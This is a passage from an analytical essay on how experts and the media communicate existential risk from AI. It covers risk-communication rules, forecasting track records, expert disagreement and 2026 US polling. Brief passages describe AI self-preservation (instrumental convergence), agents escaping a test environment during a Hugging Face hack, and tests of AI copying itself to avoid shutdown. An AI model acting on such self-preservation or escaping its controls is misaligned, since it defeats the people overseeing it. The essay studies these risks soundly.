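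On this account, a reassuring expert can have the same effect as the actors in the smoky room. A viewer who is uneasy about AI and watches a professor laugh at the idea that it is dangerous may stop talking about the risk but still think it just as likely. A survey of probability estimates alone would miss this effect.

But the actors knew nothing about the smoke. If one of them had been a fire engineer who had just inspected the building, the student would have been sensible to stay seated. So it matters a lot whether the reassuring experts have done something like an inspection, and Yudkowsky tells a story to suggest that they haven't. At a conference, a panel of famous researchers mostly agreed that AGI was far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively answered. One named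 a robot that could put away dishes without breaking them. The other named a score of 80% or more on Winograd schemas, which test whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to. The best systems then scored 50% to 60%. A few months later, a new system reached about 70%, which didn't refute the prediction but made it look less safe. One panel proves little about experts in general, but Yudkowsky's question is a good one to ask anybody who says that AI is decades from being dangerous.

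A reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that there is no alarm for an alien invasion either, and that nobody can be sure aliens exist until someone spots the first spaceship. This is a strong reply to people who treat the missing alarm as a sign of danger, since there would be no alarm whether AGI were near or impossible. Yudkowsky says he isn't claiming that AGI is imminent. He gives people a reason not to wait for experts to agree, without giving them one to raise their estimate of the chance that AGI is near.

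The events of September 2026 only partly fit Yudkowsky's prediction. Coxon's warning was open to dispute, as Yudkowsky would expect, and Marcus disputed it within days. But many people voiced their fear in public, and Yudkowsky had expected embarrassment to hold them back until very near the end. Either the end is close, as his theory would imply, or he overestimated how much embarrassment would hold people back.

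### What risk communicators advise

Peter Sandman, a consultant who has advised companies and governments on risk for more than 40 years, and his wife Jody Lanard, a physician, object to reassurance on more practical grounds. In *Crisis Communication*, Sandman and Lanard (2004) put "Don't over-reassure" first among 25 rules for emergencies such as epidemics and terrorist attacks. To over-reassure is to express more confidence in safety than the evidence supports. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) gives much the same advice in its *Basic tenets of emergency risk communication*, which says the aim is "calm concern", and in its training slides, *Psychology of a Crisis*. According to CDC's *Crisis & Emergency Risk Communication (CERC)*, the agency still bases its courses on the manual behind this advice. The most recent guidance from the World Health Organization (WHO) is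 a set of slides, *Communicating Risk and Science During Disease Outbreak*, by Izhyk (2026), an officer in its European office.

The table gives the rules that bear most on talk about AI. The reasons are mainly Sandman and Lanard's.

| Rule | Reason | Also advised by |
|---|---|---|
| Don't over-reassure | Unsure people suspect that the speaker is hiding something, and trust collapses if things get worse | CDC |
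| State your concern before the good news | Bad news may still come, and people should not drop their guard | CDC |
| Say what you don't know, and avoid absolutes | False certainty provokes hostile debate and ruins a speaker who turns out wrong | CDC, Izhyk |
| Never say "unlikely" without "awful", or the reverse | Torn listeners dwell on whichever half the speaker leaves out | |
| Admit that experts disagree | A show of agreement is useful only if the agreement is real | |
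| Don't ridicule fear | Contempt backfires, and most people called "panicking" are only worried | CDC |
| Tell people what to expect, including your own errors | People cope better with bad news when they have had warning | CDC |
| Give people something to do | Action helps them bear their fear | CDC |

The rule about "unlikely" and "awful" comes from what Sandman calls the risk communication seesaw. When people are torn about a risk and an official keeps telling them how improbable it is, they think about how terrible it would be. When the official stresses how terrible it would be, they remind themselves that it is improbable. The seesaw affects only people who are torn, and those with firm opinions keep them. *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (Sandman, 2016), which counts an AI takeover among its examples, adds that people with no opinion will probably accept whatever the speaker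 stresses. A reassuring talk about AI may therefore reassure them.

*Effective COVID-19 Crisis Communication* (Sandman and Lanard, 2020) argues that over-reassurance is most dangerous when it is hidden in an assumption, because people absorb it without noticing. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, officials talked about "the peak", which suggested that there would be only one. Reassuring people about AI by pointing to its present limits can mislead in the same way, because it leaves them to assume that the limits will last.

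In her slides, Izhyk explains that caution is needed because officials base early advice on weak evidence. When better evidence changes that advice, the public sees inconsistency and stops believing the officials. Her remedies include saying "should" or "might" instead of "will" and explaining what scientists are doing to find out more. Sandman and Lanard go further and tell experts to "proclaim" uncertainty, because journalists cut caveats and audiences forget them.

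WHO and the two consultants disagree about whether officials should speculate. Izhyk tells officials not to speculate about future scenarios that may never happen. Sandman and Lanard want them to speculate, tentatively, about both the worst case and the most likely one, because people will otherwise speculate on their own. WHO's rule makes sense for an official who will soon have laboratory results. But it would leave experts, including both Marcus and Coxon, with almost nothing to say about existential risk from AI, which consists entirely of future scenarios.

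These sources also do not provide independent support for the rules. CDC selected seven of its early recommendations from a list by Sandman, and Lanard wrote the first draft of WHO's outbreak guidelines. According to Sandman's *8 things US pandemic communicators still get wrong* (2021), WHO adopted five of the draft's six principles and rejected the one about admitting and apologizing for errors. Sandman and Lanard concede that some of the rules rest on experience and intuition without hard evidence. The experiments that Gretton and Mastroianni review in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (2025) suggest that admitting gaps in knowledge usually reduces trust only a little, while open disagreement among experts often reduces it more.

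The guidance also has a purpose other than accuracy. The overriding goal in WHO's *Communicating uncertainty in health emergencies* (2025) is to "build, maintain or restore trust". Trust in experts helps the public judge a risk well only if the experts have judged it well themselves.

### One sentence rewritten

Marcus's headline told Cooper that "AI is not going to kill all humans". It is an absolute statement with no date, although the article beneath it is more careful. An expert who shared his views and followed the rules might say this instead:

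> "It would be the worst thing that ever happened, and some people who build these systems think it could happen within ten years, so I understand why you're frightened. I think it's very unlikely by 2030, because today's AI isn't trying to take over and nobody has shown me how it could kill everyone. But I may be wrong about that, and I know much less about 2050. I'd change my mind if an AI escaped its developers and they couldn't shut it down. Meanwhile, you can ask your representatives to make companies report every escape."

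The speaker says "awful" before "unlikely", admits that experts disagree, and then accepts the listener's fear. The reassurance, with its reasons and a date, comes next in a clause that starts with "even though", and the main clause expresses the doubt. The speaker ends by saying what to watch for and offering something to do. Sandman and Lanard would probably also ask for a range of credible probabilities, which Narayanan and Kapoor would say nobody can supply.

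The new version gives the same estimate for 2030, but a listener can no longer mistake it for an estimate about 2050. It is also far too long for a headline, so an editor would probably cut it back to something like the original. Sandman's test for a speaker in that position is to imagine that things have got worse and ask what they will then wish they had said.

### Where caution and candour conflict

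Price and the communicators would both reject Marcus's headline, but they would treat an overstated warning differently. By Price's principle, a warning needs much less evidence than a dismissal. If experts apply this to what they say in public, the public hears a skewed sample of their opinions. Suppose five experts put a risk at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%. The median is 5%. If the two lowest keep quiet because they can't meet the burden of proof, the public hears a median of 10%, even though nobody has exaggerated. Price asks experts only to stop being dismissive, but those who fear being called reckless may keep quiet anyway.

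Yudkowsky's fire alarm comparison fits poorly with Sandman and Lanard's advice that experts reproduce their own level of uncertainty in the audience. A fire alarm is useful because it gets everyone out, even though it is usually false, but it can't convey how uncertain an expert is.

A 2016 dispute over extinction statistics shows how a warning can overstate the evidence. The Stern Review, a British report on the economics of climate change, had assumed a 0.1% yearly chance of human extinction for the sake of a calculation. The Global Priorities Project, which studied catastrophic risks, wrote that the review had "suggested" this figure and called it an "estimate" in a prominent quotation. *The Atlantic* then told readers that an extinction event was more than five times as likely as a car crash to kill an ordinary person. After a critic traced the number to its source, the project published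 a correction and the magazine changed its article. Sandman thought the main point still held, since people take precautions against unlikely car crashes and could do the same for extinction. Price could say the same, because his principle doesn't depend on the figure, but readers who believed the comparison were still misinformed.

Alarm may also fail to get people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, who want more public engagement with AI policy, write in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that campaigns centred on existential risk have not produced sustained mobilization, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They wrote ten months before Coxon's warning, and it is too early to know whether the reaction to that warning will last.

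Risk communicators also favor calm or alarm depending on the hazard. Sandman distinguishes warning people who are too calm about a serious hazard, calming people who are too upset about a small one, and helping people who are rightly upset to cope. To choose among these tasks, a speaker must know how big the hazard is, and experts disagree about that for AI. LeCun and Coxon could therefore both claim to be following his advice.

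Sandman and Lanard advise experts who are in doubt to "err on the alarming side". They reason that the public forgives "it's better than we feared" on the second day of a crisis more easily than "it's worse than we thought". In an epidemic, new case counts soon show whether the first warning was too strong, but nothing comparable would show this for a warning of extinction. People could therefore believe an exaggerated one for decades.

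## What AI's present limits show about later danger

Today's AI failures are reassuring only to the extent that they would be surprising if a disaster were coming. If AI would probably fail at a task today whether or not a disaster was coming, a listener learns almost nothing about later danger from the failure.

### How much one failure is worth

The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. Let *F* be the failure, *S* a future in which AI stays safe over the period the listener has in mind, and *D* a future in which it causes a disaster. Then

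$$\frac{P(S \mid F)}{P(D \mid F)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(D)} \times \frac{P(F \mid S)}{P(F \mid D)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, and the listener multiplies her odds of safety by it. If she puts the probability of disaster at 10%, her starting odds of safety are 9 to 1.

Suppose she is thinking about the whole century and hears that robots can't load a dishwasher. A disaster could still happen in 2070 even if robots are clumsy today, so she judges this failure 90% likely if a disaster lies ahead and 98% likely if not. The ratio of 98% to 90% is about 1.09, so her odds against disaster rise to 9.8 to 1, and her estimate of the chance of disaster falls only from 10% to about 9.3%.

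Suppose she is thinking about the next five years and hears that no AI agent can work unsupervised for a month. A disaster that soon would probably require an agent that could, so learning this lowers her estimate much more. But often she hears only that an expert isn't worried, and has to guess how often experts would say that if they were wrong. The inputs in the table are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

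| What she hears | Chance of hearing it if AI stays safe | Chance if disaster lies ahead | Likelihood ratio | New estimate | Estimate had she learned the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI fails at a task that matters little for a distant disaster | 98% | 90% | 1.09 | 9.3% | 36% |
| AI fails at a task that a near disaster would need | 90% | 30% | 3 | 3.6% | 44% |
| An expert is reassuring | 90% | 70% | 1.29 | 8.0% | 25% |

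The last column follows from the same inputs. If an AI's failure makes someone less worried, a success should make her more worried. Hearing from more experts helps only if they reasoned independently. Five independent reassurances would lower the 10% to about 3%, but five experts repeating the same argument would leave it near 8%.

Nobody can directly compare how often failures like today's come before safe and dangerous futures, but people can look up how long past limits lasted. If AI often overcomes a limit within a year or two of an expert pointing to it, today's failure is almost as likely if dangerous AI is coming soon as if it isn't, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

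### The record in mathematics

In July 2025, after AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Daniel Litt, a University of Toronto mathematician known for pushing back against AI hype, asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon. "Obviously not," he answered, in a post reproduced by Willison (2025). The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture related to the distribution of prime numbers, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Litt had good reasons for his answer. Olympiad contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. He thought AI still struggled with long-term planning and consistency, but acknowledged that developers might solve such problems soon.

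In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude had tried and failed to settle the hypothesis, but had found a new result on a related question. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said that the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it. The journalist Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians ran several checking programs on it and confirmed the next day that the steps were valid. The magazine's sentence fairly described the situation in August, but anyone who read it as a forecast was wrong within three months.

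Bets are better evidence of what experts believe than remarks are, because they have specific terms and put money at stake. In March 2025 Litt bet Tamay Besiroglu, who co-founded an AI company, that by 2030 AI would not be able to autonomously write papers as good as the best few of 2025 at a cost comparable to human experts'. He gave odds of 3 to 1, which made sense only if he was at least 75% sure he would win. By February 2026 he expected to lose, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026).

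Besiroglu had once lost a similar bet. In 2022, he and Matthew Barnett challenged people who thought AI might become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they bet that no more than one of a list of milestones would be reached by 2030. Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* records that the list included an Olympiad gold medal and a score above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December. Losing on the milestones doesn't settle whether the people they challenged were right about the danger.

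### Forecasts on fixed questions

Stories like these are easy to collect, so scoring many people on questions written in advance is a better test. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, whose results the Forecasting Research Institute published, did this for specialists and superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a regular panel that the institute now also runs. The panel's summer 2025 round on science drew 277 experts (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025), and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) covers the spring 2026 round. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores 421 people who answered a survey about the year ahead.

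| Forecasters | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | Average chance of four AI results: 9.7% (superforecasters), 24.6% (specialists) | All four happened |
| Tournament, 2022 | CO₂ captured from the air in 2024: 0.32 million tonnes (superforecasters), 0.60 million (specialists) | 0.01 million tonnes |
| Survey about 2025 | 62% on Cybench, a test of hacking skill | 82% |
| Survey about 2025 | 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software | 80.9% |
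| Survey about 2025 | $16 billion combined yearly revenue for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $30.4 billion |
| Survey about 2025 | 2% of Americans would call computers or technology the country's most important problem | About 0.6% |
| Expert panel, summer 2025 | 60% chance that AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 | OpenAI released a solution in September 2026 |
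| Expert panel, spring 2026 | AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May |

The last row uses a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR rates a task by how long it takes a skilled person and finds the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. When the panel's spring round opened, the highest figure for any model was an hour and a half.

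Most of the wrong forecasts of AI's abilities were too low. The tournament's superforecasters did worse on AI than the specialists. They expected far more progress in carbon capture than engineers achieved, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Across all the resolved questions, individual forecasters also did no better than a simple rule that extends the current trend. So someone who wants to know whether AI will soon manage a task may do as well by looking at the last few years of results as by asking one expert.

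The panel's 60% forecast was for 2040, and an early success doesn't make it wrong. Its 2030 forecast is more informative. Aigazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030* reports that forecast as 20%, and the event happened about a year after it was made. The squared error is 0.64, though one result can't show that the panel was badly calibrated.

Half of the people who answered the survey about 2025 thought that machines would do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The respondents' median forecasts were almost exactly right for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (40% against an actual 40.7%), and for RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks (1.1 against 1.13, where 1 is the human level). But those who thought such machines would take longer were just as accurate about 2025 as those who expected them sooner.

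### How a list of errors misleads

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that AI has "consistently surprised experts for over a decade." It cites forecasting contests in 2021 and 2023 in which people underestimated progress, and a 2022 survey in which AI researchers thought a machine was years away from writing a high-school history essay. ChatGPT appeared a few months later. These examples are real but hand-picked, like Rutherford's "moonshine", and hand-picked examples can make experts look much worse than they are.

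Suppose experts make 200 claims that AI won't do some task by a given date, and 40 of them (20%) prove wrong. If journalists remember half of the wrong claims and one in twenty of the right ones, they will have 20 wrong claims and 8 right ones to write about, and the experts will seem to be wrong 71% of the time. Collecting failed promises about AI, such as repeated predictions that driverless cars were a year away, makes experts look too optimistic in the same way.

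Writing the questions down in advance removes most of this bias but leaves a subtler one. A question such as "Will AI win an Olympiad gold medal by 2030?" can resolve "yes" in 2025 but can't resolve "no" until 2030. Before the deadline, the only such questions that have resolved are those where AI met the goal. Barnett and Besiroglu could lose their bet in 2023 but could not have won it before 2030. The same is true of the panel's question about the Millennium Prize Problems, so the record in late 2026 exaggerates how often AI advances sooner than experts expect.

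Questions that ask for a score on a fixed date don't have this problem, and in the survey about 2025 the errors went both ways. An older set of questions doesn't show constant surprise either. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reviews forecasts that a funder commissioned in 2019 from Metaculus, a forecasting website. At the time of the review, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. It also cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected progress to be too fast. However, Kestin and Soares point out that AI reached Olympiad gold more than a decade earlier than forecast on Metaculus in 2021.

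Even with these corrections, AI has beaten expectations more often than it has missed them since 2021, at least on tests of ability. Someone who hears that AI can't yet do a well-defined task should not count on that still being true in five years.

### Delays, and limits that remain

People who expect rapid progress have also had to scale back their forecasts. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), a safety researcher lowered the estimated chance that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028, because unusually fast progress in 2025 had seemed quite plausible and had not come. Months later, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE [software engineering] tasks*, on the same blog, reported that two models from Anthropic and OpenAI had beaten the author's expectations, and that Anthropic's next model did so again. A reader who saw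 only the first post would have been reassured by a slowdown that soon ended.

The title of the second post restricts its claim of AI mastery to software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check. A Lean proof is an extreme case, because a computer can check it without understanding it. AI has improved fastest where a machine can check the answer, and forecasting studies mostly cover such tasks. The record of AI overcoming past limits may therefore be a poor guide to tasks that need judgement.

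Predicting world events is one task at which AI still trails skilled humans. Several research papers had reported that language models could match superforecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) argues against trusting these results, because the papers tested the models on questions whose answers were already known and could leak into the test. In the contest that *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) describes, bots and people forecast events that had not happened yet, and a team of ten professionals beat the best bots. AI also had a milestone left to reach in software. In mid-2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) was still forecasting the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner fire its human programmers than stop using it for coding.

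Language models also still guess confidently when they don't know. After an early test of AI on research mathematics, Litt said that the models had solved about eight of the problems but had also produced thousands of pages of garbage, with errors that were hard to spot. Such errors can make a long plan fail. If nobody corrects them, a plan of 50 steps that each work 95% of the time succeeds about 8% of the time. Unreliability is therefore some protection against an AI that tries to carry out an elaborate takeover, but it makes accidents more likely if people trust the system with something important.

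Other alleged limits are hard to test. In a16z's *The Mathematician's Guide to AI*, a conversation published in September 2026, Litt still doubts that AI has the big-picture understanding behind much of mathematical progress. The Riemann proof doesn't settle whether Claude has this understanding. Alpöge released computer code without an ordinary paper, so mathematicians may need a long time to see what ideas the proof contains. Litt may be right, but a limit that no agreed test can detect is weak evidence of safety, because an AI could overcome it without anybody noticing.

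### Why experts read the same limits differently

Experts who reassure and experts who warn have seen much the same successes and failures. To find out what divides them, Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people with a background in machine learning. About 10% (111) replied, and 87 of them reached the last third of the survey. Two-thirds were academics, a sixth worked in industry and fewer than a tenth were safety researchers, most of whom came from the AI safety fellowship that paid for the study.

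Their answers fell into two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a tool that people can control, and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Others saw advanced AI as an agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. Overall, 42% agreed that AGI, which Field defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists, "is too far away to be worth worrying about". Yet 77% said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so a fair number must have agreed with both.

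Field also asked how well respondents knew four ideas from safety research. One was "instrumental convergence", the argument that an AI with almost any goal will try to stay switched on and gain control, because both help it reach the goal. Only 21% knew this idea fairly well or better, and 63% had at most heard of it. People who knew it better tended to think the risks were less overstated, but the correlation was weak at −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers. The gap between people who knew an idea and those who didn't looks larger for "scalable oversight", or ways to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Among those who knew that idea, 15% thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

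Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, so the worry could come first. Safety researchers know the terms because of their jobs, which they probably chose because they were worried, so even a few of them could produce much of a weak correlation. Field also ran a small experiment, giving each respondent one of four short readings at random. One was by Stuart Russell, and another was a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. None clearly changed anyone's views, though the test was weak, with five-minute readings and 87 people. The most worried respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning.

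*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, is better evidence on whether ignorance explains the disagreement. In spring 2023 the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project over eight weeks, and each side learned to summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics still rejected the worried group's arguments. Their median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's went from 25% to 20%.

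A listener can't assume that a reassuring expert would be alarmed after reading more, but it is still sensible to ask what the expert has read. Someone who has never considered how a disaster might happen would be reassuring almost as often if one were coming as if one weren't, so their reassurance has a likelihood ratio near 1 and is little evidence of safety.

### From ability to danger

After the Riemann proof, Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem* (2026) reported that some people wondered whether advanced superintelligence was beginning. The proof greatly weakens any reassurance that relied on AI being bad at mathematics. It is much weaker evidence about the chance of disaster, because AI would probably have become good at mathematics in a safe future too.

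The sceptics in the 2023 project expected AI to become powerful. Their median chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important fields by 2100 was 90%, slightly above the worried group's 88%. Dividing each group's estimate of catastrophe by these figures gives a chance of catastrophe, if powerful AI arrives, of roughly 0.1% for the sceptics and 23% for the worried group. Nearly all of their disagreement was about what would happen after AI became powerful. They differed on how soon it would far surpass people in every field, how often it would develop goals that threaten them, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

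Evidence about what AI can't do would do little to resolve that disagreement. The two groups also agreed much more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that within the next thousand years AI would cause human extinction, a great fall in population or very low well-being. A sceptic's estimate of 0.12% covers only extinction-level catastrophe in this century, but a listener could easily take it as an estimate of AI's danger in general.

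Experts have linked one AI ability in biology to a higher risk of a deadly epidemic. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 specialists estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving problems in laboratory experiments. Most thought AI would not do this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025.

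The specialists' numbers show how lopsided such evidence can be. Suppose one of them had given AI a 5% chance of passing the test. The estimate would fall from 0.3% to only about 0.24% if it failed, but would rise fivefold if it passed. A reassuring talk based on the failure would have had very little to support it and would have been out of date within months.

But AI can gain a dangerous ability without the harm following. The specialists also considered a future in which AI enables half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus, and they estimated the yearly risk in that future at 1.25%. They lowered the estimate to 0.4% if AI companies stopped users from getting round their safeguards and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. These precautions are a better basis for reassurance than AI failing a test, because a listener can check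 them and they still reduce the risk after AI passes.

### Which results would change minds

A result is informative only if the two sides expected different things. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts and superforecasters said they would learn little from AI beating people at the day-long research tasks in RE-Bench, because many of them already expected it by 2027. AI did this by the end of 2025. They said they would learn more if AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. In that case, the experts' median estimate of the chance of a threefold speed-up in AI progress would be 20.5%, and the superforecasters' would be 18%.

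That would help to settle how fast AI is improving. To assess the danger itself, the groups in the 2023 project looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would shift both sides' views. One of the best was whether METR or a similar body would find that AI can copy itself and avoid being shut down without human help. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would influence them. The worried group would be relieved if years passed without one. The agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 provided only part of such a demonstration, because they escaped a test environment, which is not the same as resisting shutdown.

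Even so, the participants expected one of their best questions to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. No single test is likely to make a sceptic or a believer switch sides by 2030. The participants thought economic effects and progress on most abilities, which fill much of the public argument, would be even less useful.

An expert who offers a present limit as reassurance can make it testable by naming the task and the date, and by saying how much their estimate of the risk of disaster would rise if AI managed the task. Litt's bet included the task and the date, so everyone could see when he changed his mind. It didn't include how much AI's success would raise his estimate of the risk, and most public statements about what AI cannot do leave this out too.

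## What the public believes about AI risk

Most Americans tell pollsters they are worried about AI. Far fewer expect it to kill everyone, and very few rank it among the issues they care about most. Some people are probably far too frightened and others not frightened enough, so the same reassuring statement can make one person's estimate of the risk more accurate and another's less accurate.

### The autumn of 2026

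On 8 September 2026 Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, where he had also worked, was acting responsibly. Within days Hubinger's estimate of the risk had also spread worldwide, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The heads of both companies called for slower development, while President Trump called the warnings a "hoax". People polled that autumn could therefore have heard both alarm and reassurance.

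Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico on 13–15 September. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that in a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 39% said AI was having a negative effect on society and 11% said it was having a positive one. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it.

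The most quoted figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, which asked "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Of the respondents, 38% said very concerned, 35% somewhat, 14% not so concerned and 11% not at all. A week later, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported an AP-NORC poll in which 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control.

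Most of these people fear other AI risks more than extinction. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) survey of 2,545 adults on 9–13 October, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% of it eliminating many jobs, and 33% of human extinction, according to WOND Radio's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), which carries ABC's account. Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, and 52% chose humans using AI to do harm, while 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Marcus's argument that machines aren't trying to take over doesn't address the more common worry.

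### How the question changes the answer

Quinnipiac's 73% and ABC's 33% give very different pictures of the same country, though the polls were only two weeks apart. Other poll formats widen the gap. YouGov, a polling firm that surveys people who sign up for its panel, asked 20,810 Americans in 2023 about AI ending the human race. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken three months before Coxon resigned. In 2024, Rethink Priorities, a think tank, asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things they thought most likely to cause extinction within 100 years, and compared the results with a YouGov poll that had offered Britons a list.

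| Question | Poll | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How concerned are you that AI "could potentially threaten human survival"? | Quinnipiac University Poll, US, September 2026 | 73% very or somewhat |
| How great is the risk that AI could destroy humanity? | Politico, in Anadolu Agency, US, September 2026 | 63% at least moderate |
| How likely is AI to destroy humanity? | Yahoo/YouGov, in SmarterArticles, US, October 2025 | 53% very or somewhat |
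| How concerned are you that AI "will cause the end of the human race"? | YouGov, US, 2023 | 46% very or somewhat |
| Is there a high risk of extinction from AI? | ABC, in WOND Radio, US, October 2026 | 33% yes |
| Is extinction from AI likely? | Jain, US voters, May–June 2026 | 27% yes |
| Which of these are the likeliest causes of extinction? (pick up to three) | YouGov, in Rethink Priorities, Britain, 2023 | 17% picked AI |
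| What are the three likeliest causes of extinction? (no list) | Rethink Priorities, Britain, 2024 | 9% named AI |

One person could hold the majority view on almost every row of the table. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% may well be somewhat concerned that AI "could potentially threaten" survival, because that wording covers even unlikely threats. The same person would say that extinction isn't likely, and would write down nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic before AI. Concern also depends on both how likely an outcome is and how bad it would be, so a concern scale can't show whether anyone's estimate of the probability is too high.

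Other differences are harder to explain. The Yahoo and Jain polls both asked whether the outcome was likely, but the share who said it was likely was almost twice as high in one as in the other, a gap of 26 points. The higher figure was also the older one, even though worry about AI generally grew between the two polls. Yahoo surveyed all adults and Jain surveyed registered voters, but that difference seems too small to account for the gap. Many people probably settle on an answer only when they see the options.

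Britons were about twice as likely to pick AI from a list as to think of it themselves, even though the people who wrote their own answers named more causes. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may find the danger plausible only when somebody mentions it, or that they may have already thought of it but feared looking silly. The second explanation matches Yudkowsky's smoky room example, but these polls don't show which explanation is right.

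Answers also depend on whether a survey offers a middle option. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys and found that many people take a middle answer when there is one. When the Pew Research Center let people say they were equally concerned and excited about AI, 37% did, while 52% were more concerned and 9% more excited. ABC made respondents choose a side, and 57% called AI bad for society and 42% good. Politico asked people to choose between a pause and carrying on, and 48% backed a pause, but when Quinnipiac offered four options, only 30% wanted companies to stop until someone can evaluate the systems' safety, and 47% preferred to slow down. Some people also have no opinion. A Pew researcher told 80,000 Hours, which makes a podcast about careers and global problems, that up to about a fifth of people choose "not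 sure" on some questions about AI.

Roser left out polls of people who had signed up to answer surveys, because such polls can be very inaccurate. One found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but Pew found 3% when it asked a randomly recruited panel the same question. By that standard, the ABC figure deserves more trust than YouGov's. Roser's main finding is that more Americans were negative than positive about AI in all five surveys he kept.

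### Before and after the warnings

To judge whether the warnings changed what people think, it helps to know how fast answers to existing poll questions were changing before September. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) and Semafor reported on earlier rounds of two of these questions, and Pew Research Center (2026) has asked about concern and excitement since 2021.

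| Repeated question | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| **Spanning the warnings** | | |
| AI is having a negative effect on society (Reuters) | 36%, August 2026 | 39%, September 2026 |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 55%, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 |
| **Before the warnings** | | |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Bloomberg) | 44%, April 2025 | 55%, March 2026 |
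| AI does more harm than good (Semafor) | 31%, 2025 | Nearly 40%, May 2026 |
| More concerned than excited (Pew Research Center) | 50%, June 2025 | 52%, June 2026 |

The 3-point rise in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, which made headlines as a new high, is small enough to be chance. The September poll had a margin of error of 3 points. If August's was similar, the margin on the difference between the two is about 4 points. Of those polled, 69% said they had followed reports of AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. Even if the whole rise was real and happened only in this group, about one in 23 of them would have changed their answer.

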